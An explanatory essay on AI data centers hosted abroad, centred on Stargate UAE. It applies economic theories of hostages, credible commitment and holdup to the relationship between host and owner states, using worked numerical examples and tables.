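# Hosted AI compute as a mutual hostage between host and owner states

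## What is hosted AI compute, and why call it a hostage?

Hosted AI compute is computing power for artificial intelligence that is located in one country while another country's firms or laws control it. It comes mostly from specialized chips that companies install by the tens of thousands in data centers. The host state has the machines on its territory, while the owner state decides whether new chips, repairs and AI models keep arriving. Economists and scholars of international relations use the word "hostage" for something valuable that one party to a deal leaves in the other's power, and hosted compute looks like a deal in which each state holds a hostage.

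A prominent example is Stargate UAE, a data center under construction in Abu Dhabi for the American AI developer OpenAI. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data center directory, listed its running capacity as zero in November 2026. Epoch AI expected 200 megawatts by December and one gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear power plant, by about January 2028, at a capital cost of $37.9 billion. This schedule is partly extrapolated because Epoch AI's latest detailed satellite image dates from November 2025. The gigawatt is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described as the largest such deployment outside the United States.

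If the two governments fell out once the machines were running, the UAE could seize the site or switch off its electricity. The US government could refuse the export licences that firms need to ship advanced AI chips to foreign buyers. According to Epoch AI, reported agreements would let the Emirati AI firm G42, its American partner Oracle or both acquire 100,000 of the best chips a year from the American designer Nvidia, and refusing licences would end those shipments. New AI models could stop arriving too. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on the siting of AI data centers (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), points out that a model on a local data center falls behind without continuing access to its provider.

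### The players

The host state is the country where the cluster is located, here the UAE. The owner state, usually the United States, is the country whose firms own or run the cluster, or whose law controls its chips and models. The operator is the company that runs the data center day to day, and the chip maker supplies the processors. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that almost all AI computing power depends on a single chip foundry in Taiwan. American control over supply therefore relies more on export law than on American factories.

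"Owner" can be ambiguous because most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. At Stargate UAE, for example, Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips and that OpenAI uses them. Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE*, a listing in a commercial directory, gives OpenAI as the operator of both buildings. G42 leads the wider campus project, and the UAE's national security adviser controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). A cluster's location doesn't establish who uses it either, because customers can rent many clusters remotely, as Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) say of their own national totals in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

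The United States still counts as the owner state in Abu Dhabi, because American law governs the chips and an American company's models are to run on them. The split does change what the American side would lose in a seizure. If the UAE took chips that an Emirati firm had paid for, OpenAI would lose the use of them and perhaps control of any models stored there, but the American side would not lose $37.9 billion.

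### What a cluster consists of

A cluster is a large set of AI chips in one data center, linked to train or run AI models. The chips need servers, network equipment, cooling, transformers and backup generators, and a staff of engineers to keep everything working. The chips and other computing equipment account for about 80% of the capital cost of a current data center, and the building, electrical systems and everything else make up the rest, according to Bank of America research that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. At that ratio, some $30 billion of Stargate UAE's projected cost would go on equipment that operators typically replace every three to six years. The cooling, transformers and generators cost less, but Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) observes that disabling any of them can take a large cluster offline.

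The most portable valuables inside the data center are the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, copied the model.

Training sets those numbers. The cluster works through enormous amounts of data and adjusts the weights step by step, often for weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Training can happen almost anywhere with enough chips and power. Brookings notes that inference benefits from being near users, because answers arrive sooner and moving the data costs less.

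Interrupting training delays the developer's next model, while interrupting inference affects whoever relies on the current one, which may include the host. The Straits Times reported that Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. If that happened, the UAE could not switch off the cluster without disrupting its own ministries and banks.

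### Why firms build abroad

Speed matters most in the financial model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues built to compare a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center across ten countries. A year's delay costs the US data center about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, while doubling its electricity price costs about $441 million. Delay is expensive because chips bring in no revenue until they have power, and a data center of that size could bring in nearly $200 million a month. They estimate that a typical project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. UAE officials can direct state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects.

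Two months is a small margin, and the Emirati figure predates the 2026 war with Iran. The stronger reason to go abroad is that the American advantage may not last. Connecting a new power source to the US grid took five years on average in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s, and opposition to data centers is growing in several states. In the same model, one more year of delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth.

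The Gulf also attracts AI developers because they need huge amounts of outside capital, which its sovereign wealth funds have. Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, describes MGX, which the Emirati state investor Mubadala and G42 launched in 2024, as a $100 billion AI infrastructure investment firm. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, OpenAI signed another series of agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, while Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

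Closeness to users is a weaker motive than it sounds. Soliman lists the Gulf's position between Europe, Asia and Africa among its advantages, because shorter distances mean shorter delays. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say such delays matter little in most present uses of AI, though self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation could change that. Jurisdiction may matter more today. Many countries have privacy and data rules that require some work to happen within their borders, so a cluster in Abu Dhabi does not satisfy such a rule in Germany or India.

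Host states have their own reasons for hosting AI compute. Soliman describes the Gulf states' spending on AI as a hedge against the decline of oil and a way to keep their influence when oil no longer secures it. Hosting also lets a government tax the operator, inspect the site and require local partners. But it requires a large supply of electricity. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports an estimate that the Abu Dhabi campus, at full capacity, could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Power plants and transmission lines on that scale would have few other customers if the chips stopped coming, so the host, too, commits money that it could not easily get back.

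### Where compute stands and who runs it

Most AI compute is still in the United States. Epoch AI put the American share of the world's AI cluster performance at about three-quarters in May 2025, with China second at 15%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), which draws on customs records, estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The two estimates use different methods, so the lower American figure doesn't show a decline. The United States took 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share is about 18% if measured by number of chips instead of computing power, because many of its chips are weaker.

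Subtracting the American and Chinese shares leaves about 18% of the compute since 2022 for all other countries. Nearly all American compute abroad must fall within that 18%, which is also very unevenly spread. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, cites an Oxford analysis in which only 32 countries host data centers suited to advanced AI work and more than 150 have none.

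Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The fullest evidence on who runs data centers outside the United States comes from *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* by Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025). They searched public sources on 193 countries and found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 of them, worth a total of $360 billion. They recorded each operator's nationality, counting companies that provide cloud services from the site as operators. They used investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity because few projects disclose their chips.

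| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese (including within China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American firms ran under a fifth of the projects, but these accounted for nearly half of the total value, and more than half of the value of AI projects. Among projects with a known operator, American firms' share of the value was about three-quarters. Many governments pay for local data centers in the name of digital sovereignty, the idea that a state should control its own digital systems. But the host country's own firms are known to have run projects worth only 11% of the total value in this sample. Every AI project with information about its processors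 used American-designed ones.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's compute American law might reach. They start from an industry estimate that 54% of world data center capacity is in the United States, then add the 48% of the remaining 46% that American companies operate, for a total of 76%. The 54% covers data centers of all kinds and now looks too low for AI. Using Epoch AI's 72% instead, and applying the 56% American-operated share for AI projects only to the 18% of compute outside both the United States and China, gives about 82%. This figure is rough because the review's data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf deals, and a quarter of the AI projects by value had no known operator. Legal reach also doesn't guarantee control, which depends on whether the company cooperates and how the host government responds.

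Chinese firms also run compute abroad, but on a much smaller scale. Outside China they operated 6% of the projects in the review, or 1% by value, mostly in South Asia and in African countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Senegal. Limited public data probably hides some of their projects, according to the review. Only five countries, including Kenya and Saudi Arabia, had both American and Chinese operators. Chinese companies also rent machines abroad that they do not run. In 2025 Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, cited media reports that Chinese clients were the main customers of Malaysia's cloud data centers. Such tenants depend on the host country and, where the chips are American, also on the US government.

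### Hostages, promises and holdup

The terms for these dependencies also apply to much smaller deals. Suppose a baker rents a shop and spends $40,000 building a brick oven into the back wall. Nobody can move the oven, and the bricks would sell for $2,000. The other $38,000 is a sunk cost, meaning the baker cannot recover it by leaving. When the lease comes up for renewal, the landlord can ask for much higher rent, knowing the baker will pay a lot to avoid abandoning the oven. Economists call this holdup, which means demanding better terms from a partner after it has made an investment that is expensive to move.

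Now suppose the oven also warms the landlord's flats upstairs, which have no other heating, and the baker can let the fire go out. The landlord holds the oven and the baker holds the heat, so each has a hostage, something the other values and that the holder can destroy, keep or withhold if the other breaks a promise. This arrangement is a mutual hostage, and it makes the landlord's promise of a steady rent more believable. If the landlord would lose more from a winter of cold, empty flats than the higher rent would bring in, the promise is a credible commitment, one that others believe because the promiser would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

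In Abu Dhabi, the host state could seize the cluster, and the owner state could cut off the chips, upkeep and models. Such hostages matter more between states than between businesses, because a business can take a broken lease to court, but no court can reliably make a government hand back a data center or restore an export licence.

But a hostage that deters a broken promise can also back up a demand. The baker could threaten to put out the fire unless the rent comes down. Published analyses of hosted compute describe both possibilities. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that helping allies build data centers gives them a greater stake in American success, and Soliman expects AI deals to anchor the Gulf states in the American technology sphere. Yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues also compare hosts of compute to the oil exporters of OPEC, and suggest that hosts of even a single-digit share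 of world supply could do real harm if they could credibly take it offline. Brookings warns that host states could use such leverage over the United States in a diplomatic dispute, and that the leverage would be hard to undo because moving the clusters would be costly. Whether this exposure steadies the partnership or invites extortion depends on how much each side would lose in a break, how soon, and what replacement it could find.

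## When does giving a hostage make a promise believable?

A hostage makes a promise credible only if the giver values the hostage enough and keeping the promise keeps the hostage safe. The economists Thomas Schelling and Oliver Williamson worked out much of this reasoning. Schelling was mainly interested in enemies and Williamson in firms. States that share a data center have something in common with both enemies and firms.

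### Promises without a court

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper knows that he would have no reason to keep quiet once free. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, do such a thing in front of the kidnapper. The secret then serves as a hostage, and the kidnapper can let the prisoner go because he can reveal it if the prisoner talks.

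Businesses benefit from the same kind of exposure. Schelling points out that a company gains from other people's right to sue it, because otherwise few would lend it money or sign a contract with it. Governments often have no court to enforce their promises, so rulers whose partners distrusted them once sent people to live with those partners as hostages. Schelling saw the nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union as a modern version of this practice. Each side could kill the other's civilians from thousands of miles away, so neither had to hold them physically.

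Hosted compute involves two kinds of hostage. The host state physically holds the cluster, as rulers once held other rulers' relatives, while the owner state can withhold next year's chips from a distance.

Schelling argued that the nuclear balance is stable only if each side can still hurt the other after being struck first. A missile that the enemy could easily destroy on the ground is a poor deterrent, and its vulnerability gives its owner a reason to fire early. Similarly, a state's leverage over its partner in a data center deters betrayal only if it would survive the betrayal. If the host seized the data center, the US government could still block next year's chip shipments to the host. A remote off switch would deter much less if the host's engineers could disconnect it first.

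### Williamson's buyer and supplier

In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) applied the idea of hostages to trade between firms. The article distinguishes threats, which rivals use to gain an advantage, from commitments, which partners use to support an exchange. Both usually involve specialized investments that are hard to reverse. Williamson (1985) reworked the article into two chapters of *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*.

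In the basic model, a buyer wants a supplier to make a product that the buyer will resell. The supplier can use general-purpose equipment, which it could put to other work if the buyer cancelled, or invest in special-purpose equipment, which is cheaper to run but involves a sunk cost. The buyer places its order, then the supplier invests. Later the buyer learns how much the product will sell for and either confirms or cancels the order. Suppliers compete until they just break even on average, so the buyer pays for any risk it puts on them.

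A numerical example makes Williamson's algebraic result easier to see. Suppose the product could fetch anything from $0 to $100, with every amount equally likely. Making it costs $60 with the general-purpose equipment. With the special-purpose equipment it costs $30, plus $10 that the supplier must spend in advance and cannot recover.

Without a hostage, the supplier has to recover its $10 from the orders that the buyer confirms. It breaks even at a price of $50, because the buyer then confirms half the time and each confirmed order brings in $20 more than the $30 it costs to make. But the buyer cancels whenever the product would fetch less than $50. One time in five, it would fetch between $30 and $50, so the firms miss a worthwhile trade.

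Now suppose the buyer hands over a $10 hostage, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels. The price can fall to $40. The supplier is $10 ahead whether the buyer confirms or cancels, which exactly covers its sunk cost. The buyer can either pay $40 or lose $10, so it confirms whenever the product would fetch more than $30. Every worthwhile trade now takes place, and offering the hostage leaves the buyer better off.

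| Arrangement | Price | Orders confirmed | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose equipment | $60.00 | 40% | $8.00 |
| Special-purpose equipment, no hostage | $50.00 | 50% | $12.50 |
| Special-purpose equipment, $10 hostage that the supplier can use in full | $40.00 | 70% | $14.50 |
| Special-purpose equipment, $10 hostage that the supplier cannot use | $45.51 | 64% | $10.80 |

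In the basic model, a hostage should be worth as much to the supplier who holds it as to the buyer who gives it. The last row of the table shows what happens when the supplier can't use the hostage. The buyer sometimes cancels for honest reasons, and the hostage is then wasted. The supplier still has to recover its loss through the price, so the buyer does worse than with no hostage at all. In Williamson's notation, the best result requires h = k and α = 1, where k is the supplier's sunk cost, h is what the buyer loses with the hostage, and α is the share of that value that the supplier receives.

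A hostage that is of little use to its holder is safer to give, because the holder may cheat to keep a valuable one. The basic model leaves this danger out. A supplier who wants to keep the hostage could provoke a cancellation or rely on a legal technicality. Williamson gives the example of a king who loves two daughters equally and must give one as a hostage. He does better to send the ugly one, because she guarantees his promise just as well and her captor has less reason to keep her. Such a hostage works if it only has to show that its giver is reliable, but not if it also has to cover the holder's losses.

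Money would be the ideal hostage in the basic model because everyone can use it, but that also invites cheating. The supplier could claim to have invested $10, spend only $5 and then contrive a breach to keep the buyer's bond. Williamson thinks this danger is greatest when the supplier could use its equipment to enter the buyer's line of business.

Williamson's alternative is for each firm to buy something specialized from the other. Suppose two firms sell to each other at a price of 2, and each spends 1 to make what it sells. If one firm could resell what it buys for only slightly less than 2, it would rather refuse the goods. But refusing would also end its own sales, on which it earns 1, so it keeps trading. Each firm keeps its own equipment, so neither holds anything of the other's that it could confiscate. A host state's power plants fit this arrangement because they stay under the host's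 control and lose much of their value if the chips stop arriving, but the cluster does not because it stands on the host's territory.

### One condition for both states

When both sides have given hostages, the same condition applies to each of them. Call one state i and its partner j. State i keeps its promise if

V_i + h_i ≥ g_i + a_i·h_j

The left side is what state i would lose by breaking the promise. V_i is the value of continued dealing, such as other trade or military cooperation, and h_i is the hostage that i has given. The right side is what i would gain, where g_i is the direct benefit of breaking the promise, h_j is the partner's hostage, and a_i is the share of h_j that i could use if it kept that hostage. Each item should count only once, so if next year's chips are the host's hostage, they should not also count towards V_i.

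In the first case, continued dealing is worth nothing (V = 0). If the host seized the cluster, it would lose 6 in chips, upkeep and models. It would gain 1 directly and 4 from being able to use 40% of a cluster worth 10. The host stays loyal because the loss of 6 exceeds the gain of 5. If nothing else changes, the host defects once the cluster is worth more than 12.5. At 20, for example, it would gain 9 and still lose only 6.

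The owner would lose the cluster, worth 10, if it cut off the host. Suppose it would gain 2 directly, perhaps by freeing scarce chips for use at home, and could recover 3, half the value of the withheld supplies, by selling them elsewhere. The owner stays loyal because 10 is more than 2 + 3. Doubling the cluster gives the owner a stronger reason to stay loyal, because it then has 20 to lose.

So the same investment strengthens the owner's promise and weakens the host's. With these numbers, both promises hold only if the cluster is worth between 5 and 12.5. Both can still hold for a larger cluster if the host's stake grows with it. For a cluster worth 20, the host would need 9 at risk instead of 6, or other dealings with the owner worth at least 3.

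A hostage's usefulness to its holder matters more than its size. If each side could make full use of whatever it kept, the host would need at least 1 more at risk than the owner, and the owner would need at least 2 more than the host. These conditions can't both be met, so no pair of hostages would work, however large. Only the value of continued dealing could then give both sides enough reason to keep their promises.

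Local ownership of the chips makes the host more reliable and the owner state less so. If an Emirati firm owns them, as may be the case at Stargate UAE, the owner state has less at risk, say 4 instead of 10. The host's temptation to break its promise then falls from 5 to 2.6, but the owner state now has a reason to break its own promise, because 4 is less than 2 + 3.

These sums assume that the victim of a broken promise is certain to retaliate. But an owner state that stops exports also loses sales, so it may not retaliate. If the host thought there was only an 80% chance of a cutoff, its expected loss would fall from 6 to 4.8, and it would defect even with the smaller cluster. The condition also describes a single moment, whereas the gain from breaking a promise may grow over time.

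### How good a hostage is a cluster?

A host state that builds power plants for a cluster is much like Williamson's supplier, and the cluster is the hostage it holds from its customer. If the US government cut off supplies without good reason, a host that could keep using the chips would have some compensation for its power plants. In this respect, it is an advantage that working chips are useful to whoever holds them.

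The chips' value to the host is a serious drawback for the owner. The host could use them for its own models or rent them out, so they are closer to money than to a hostage the holder has little use for. A host with its own AI industry also comes close to Williamson's worst case, in which the holder of the hostage can move into the giver's business. Such a host could, for instance, accuse the operator of breaking local security rules and take over the site as a penalty.

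The owner's concern seems to matter more for hosted compute, because the two states have no court to rule on whether a breach was genuine. A lower a_i is therefore safer for the owner, though it leaves the host with less compensation if the owner cheats. The actual value of a_i depends on whether the host could run a seized cluster without American software, parts and engineers. The 40% in the example is only an assumption.

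*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) describes a new employee who buys a house near work. The employer is about to spend money on training and wants some sign that the employee will stay. The house serves as a hostage because leaving would now mean selling it and moving the family, which makes the employee's promise more believable. It also gives the employer no reason to force the employee to leave, since the employer gains nothing from the sale.

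Raub analyses such cases with the trust game. One player decides whether to trust another, who then decides whether to honor that trust or abuse it. Without a hostage, a selfish second player would abuse it, so the first player never trusts and both lose the benefits of honored trust. A hostage solves the problem if the second player values it more than the extra profit from abuse. This is the simplest form of the condition for the two states, h_i > g_i, in which continued dealing and the partner's hostage have no value.

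According to Raub, a hostage can also be a signal if a reliable partner loses less by giving one than an unreliable partner would. A host government might send such a signal by building power plants suited only to American-supplied clusters, because the plants would be a worse investment if it secretly planned to change sides. The signal would be weak if Chinese chips could use the same electricity.

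Raub's fuller model also includes bad luck, which limits how valuable a hostage should be. If the giver can lose its hostage by accident even when everyone behaves well, a very valuable hostage may not be worth giving. A missile from a third country would count as such an accident, because the owner would lose its cluster even though the host had kept its word. The owner should therefore hesitate to put too much compute in one exposed place.

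### Why the hostage must be safe when its giver complies

A threat against a hostage has no force if whoever gave the hostage expects to lose it anyway. The threat also needs what the political scientist Reid Pauly calls coercive assurance, a credible pledge not to carry it out once the other side has complied. In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), Pauly argues that governments and scholars have focused on making threats believable and neglected these assurances. Pauly found that US National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

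The condition for the two states can include assurance. Let q be the chance that state i loses its hostage if it breaks its promise, and r the chance that it loses the hostage even if it complies. Only the difference affects i's choice, so (q − r)·h_i replaces h_i in the condition. In the example with a cluster worth 10, the host needs at least 5 on the left side to keep its promise. If punishment for a breach is certain, the host defects once it puts the chance of being cut off despite complying above one in six. The owner has more to lose, so it would keep sending chips until it put the chance of an unprovoked seizure above one in two.

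A strong state can easily carry out its threats, but little stops it from demanding more after the other side gives in. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma, because steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the promise of restraint less believable. The dilemma may help explain why American threats often fail. Pauly cites three counts, which put their success rate at 18%, 29% and 31%. These low rates alone don't show that weak assurances are to blame, since governments also resist excessive demands.

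Iraq's dealings with UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s are a more direct illustration. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) quotes Tariq Aziz, a senior Iraqi minister, complaining to the inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack whether it complied or not. Libya, by contrast, dismantled its nuclear program after repeatedly seeking and receiving American assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. The United States intervened militarily against that regime in 2011, which is unlikely to have made later assurances easier to believe.

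Cebul and colleagues also tested the idea in a March 2018 survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognize Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had the stronger forces in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands or pressed Vietnam for more. When China was stronger, participants found its threat more credible but its promise of restraint less credible. They found the promise more credible when China had kept its deal with Vietnam. Participants were more willing to accept China's demand when they believed both the threat and the promise.

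Pauly gives three reasons why a target might expect punishment even after complying, and all three could apply to export licences for AI chips. First, the stronger side may have several demands, so a host that gave way over Chinese technology could still lose its chips in an argument about oil. Second, several actors may be able to punish, so Congress might still want to penalize a host that had satisfied the Commerce Department. Third, compliance may reveal something new. If a host opens its data centers to inspectors, they may find a customer that Washington didn't know about.

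Schelling's work helps explain why multiple demands are so dangerous. In one example, two players face two separate decisions, and neither player has a useful threat in either one. Once the decisions are negotiated together, one player can threaten to spoil the outcome of the first decision to get their way on the second. A cluster that began as security for a promise about chips could become leverage in a dispute over a military base. Schelling notes that a player who fears such a threat is better off keeping the negotiations separate.

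Pauly proposes similar remedies. The stronger side can attach each punishment to one demand, show that it controls anyone who might punish independently, and share what it already knows with the target. An American administration would find the second remedy especially hard to apply to chips, because it can't bind its successor or always stop Congress from passing a new law. A system that automatically disabled chips whenever it detected a violation would make the threat very credible, but every false alarm would punish a host that had kept its word.

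### What experiments show

In laboratory experiments, researchers can change the hostage and keep everything else the same. *Hostages as a Commitment Device* (Raub and Keren, 1993) combines a model of hostage posting with an empirical test of several scenarios. A companion article, Keren and Raub's *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting*, applies the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both would be better off if neither cheated. Raub reports, in a review of this work and later experiments, that trust and cooperation increase strongly when the hostage compensates its holder for being cheated.

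That result is a problem for anyone who wants to make clusters useless to the host. People in these experiments seem to care about what they would have left after a betrayal, as well as what the betrayer would lose. If governments think the same way, a host may be unwilling to spend billions on power plants in return for a hostage it could destroy but never use.

Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof (2017), in *Fostering Cooperation Through the Enhancement of Own Vulnerability*, let players choose how severely their partner could punish them. In one version, players set their own vulnerability in a single step. In another, they increased it gradually and could make each step depend on what the other player did. Players learned to cooperate only when they had one of these options. Those who wanted to cooperate made themselves more vulnerable in the gradual version than in the single-step version,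 and this led to more cooperation.

Schelling had expected small steps to help. If two people each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross on condition that the other does too, each will be tempted to back out once the other has paid. If they split the money into many small payments, neither ever risks more than one payment. Data centers, including the one in Abu Dhabi, also grow in phases. But small steps keep the risk low only if both sides take them. In the worked example, a cluster that grew slowly from 10 to 20 would still pass the tipping point at 12.5 unless the host put more at risk as well.

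Economists usually recruit students for laboratory games of this kind, so the results may not apply to governments. Cebul and colleagues faced a similar objection to their survey of ordinary citizens. They cite research suggesting that political elites are more patient than the public and better at anticipating an opponent's moves. If ordinary people pay attention to assurances, they argue, leaders probably do too, although the size of the effect could differ. This argument also applies fairly well to student experiments on hostages. An experiment can show that people understand the mechanism and respond in the expected direction, but not how large a cluster has to be before a government is tempted to seize it.

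Some of the cooperation in laboratory experiments may also come from gratitude. Raub notes that people may see a hostage as a kindness and want to repay it, even if the hostage is too small to change anyone's incentives. Gratitude is likely to matter less between states, for example when one grants the other an export licence.

Another important difference is that players in a laboratory know what everyone stands to gain or lose, while host and owner states have to guess at each other's stakes. In the laboratory, the experimenter also enforces the loss of a hostage exactly as the instructions describe. States have to carry out any punishment themselves and bear the losses it causes them, often against the wishes of companies and ministries at home that profit from the arrangement.

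## When does a sunk investment invite holdup instead?

A host state can profit from a foreign data center without seizing it. Once the operator has built there, the state can ask for more by raising the price of electricity, adding a tax or holding back a permit. The operator keeps running the machines, so the host needs no engineers or spare parts of its own. Giving a hostage that its holder cannot use, as Williamson suggested, makes seizure less attractive but does little to prevent this kind of holdup.

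### What holdup can extract

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explain holdup with a printing press. A publisher leases the press for $5,500 a day. The owner spends $1,500 a day running it and could earn the equivalent of $1,000 a day by moving it elsewhere. The remaining $3,000 is the press's quasi-rent, the value of an asset where it stands minus its value in its next best use. If a second publisher nearby would pay $3,500, the first can push the price down by almost $2,000 before the owner switches customers. Without a second publisher, all $3,000 is at risk. The owner needs the full $5,500 to recover the cost of the press, so anyone who expected holdup would not have bought one.

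A data center is exposed to holdup because its site has only one government, much as a printing press is exposed when only one publisher can use it. Suppose a cluster is worth 10 where it stands and 6 if the operator moves it. Its quasi-rent, the value lost by moving, is 4, so the host can demand up to 4 before the operator does better by leaving. If the host can also stop the chips from leaving, perhaps by refusing customs clearance, the operator has no other use for them and all 10 is exposed. How much value survives a move depends partly on the hardware. Brookings notes that standalone chips such as Nvidia's H100 are portable enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's WSE-3 is much harder to steal.

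Holdup works in both directions. The owner of the press could claim it had broken down just before the newspaper was due, and ask for more money to fix it. Klein and colleagues describe a soft ice cream chain that made its franchisees buy most of their equipment but rented them one patented part for $1 a month. Without that part the equipment had little resale value, so a franchisee who cut corners on quality had a lot to lose. But a dishonest chain could also have used the part to extract money from honest franchisees. A host whose own firms buy the chips is in a position similar to a franchisee's if the US government can still withhold licences and American companies can withdraw their models.

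A contract that protects one side can expose the other. In Klein and colleagues' account, General Motors agreed in 1919 to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, so that Fisher could safely invest in specialized machinery. Because this exposed General Motors to high prices, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6%. Demand then soared, General Motors came to see the price as far too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' factories. General Motors ended the dispute in 1926 by buying the rest of Fisher. A data center operator cannot end a dispute with a host government through a buyout, and a government that keeps its promise on electricity prices can still change its tax law.

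Fear of holdup causes waste even if nobody attempts it. Klein and colleagues expect firms to pay for standby facilities they would not otherwise need, or to choose less specialized investments. An AI company might keep spare capacity in another country or send only its less important work to the host.

### The obsolescing bargain

An investor's bargaining position often weakens over time. Before a mine exists, the government needs a company's money and expertise, and the company can still go elsewhere, so the company gets good terms. Once the mine is running, the government can reopen the deal because the company cannot move the mine. The economist Raymond Vernon called this shift of power the obsolescing bargain in 1971.

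Rich democracies reopen deals too. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, point out that the British government raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982. The companies could not move their oil fields to another country, but oil prices also jumped in those years, so holdup may not explain the whole increase.

Other researchers doubted that the idea applied to manufacturing. In the Mexican car industry, for example, local businesses came to depend on the foreign manufacturers and lobbied for them, which may have strengthened the foreign companies over time. A data center's buildings and power connections are as hard to move as a mine, but like a car factory, it needs regular supplies of new technology from abroad.

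### Why investment starts small

Thomas and Worrall wanted to know what deal an investor and a host would make if no court could enforce it. In their model, the investor decides each year how much to invest, and the project produces some output. The host then either accepts its agreed share or takes everything. If it takes everything, the investor never returns. The host keeps the deal if

t + αV ≥ r(I)

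where t is the host's share this year, V is the value of everything it expects from next year on, α is what next year's dollar is worth today, and r(I) is the output from an investment of I. A bigger investment produces more for the host to take, so the investor must also promise it more.

These numbers scale up one of Thomas and Worrall's examples. An investment of I million dollars produces 20√I million dollars of output, so the most profitable annual investment is $100 million. Both sides value a dollar next year at 80 cents today, and the investor sets the terms.

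| Year | Investment ($m) | Output ($m) | Host's share ($m) | Investor's profit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 105 | 0 | 77 |
| 2 | 43 | 131 | 0 | 88 |
| 3 | 67 | 164 | 0 | 97 |
| 4 and after | 100 | 200 | 41 | 59 |

The host could take $105 million in the first year. It waits because $41 million a year, starting three years later, is worth as much today. If the investor had started with $100 million on the same terms, the host would have taken the $200 million instead.

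The host's rewards come late because a promised payment deters holdup only until the host receives it. A dollar due in year four gives the host a reason to honor the deal in years one, two and three as well. If the terms had to be the same every year, the investor's best deal would be to invest $64 million and pay the host $32 million. That deal would be worth $320 million to the investor today, compared with $361 million for the deal in the table.

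The investor's profit falls in year four, much as Vernon would have predicted, but here the investor planned for it. The journal version, Thomas and Worrall (1994), also finds that investment starts too low and that the investor's expected future returns decline over time. A host's rising share therefore does not prove holdup, because it may be the delayed reward that made the investment possible. The model could also explain tax holidays, in which a government charges a new investor little or no tax for the first few years.

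The model depends on the investor's threat never to return after a seizure, which is hard to believe because both sides could gain from a new deal. Thomas and Worrall therefore also tried a milder punishment, in which the investor returns on the terms worst for the host. The same pattern appeared, but the host had to be more patient. In their example, investment can reach its most profitable level if the host values next year's dollar at 50 cents or more under the original threat, and at about 71 cents or more under the milder one.

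### Do short-lived chips protect the owner?

The basic version of Thomas and Worrall's model assumes that equipment wears out completely each year, so the host always needs the investor's next payment. AI chips need regular replacement, so a data center is closer to this assumption than a mine is. The host has more reason to seize equipment that lasts longer, because it can keep using that equipment afterward.

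Suppose a new cluster costs 10, with 8 for chips and other computing equipment and 2 for everything else. Assume the equipment loses its value evenly over four years and the rest keeps its value. The operator has 10 at stake at first, 6 after two years and 2 just before it replaces the equipment. The host has the most to gain from holdup when the chips are new. Just before a replacement, it has little left to extract and could miss out on the next generation of chips if there is a quarrel.

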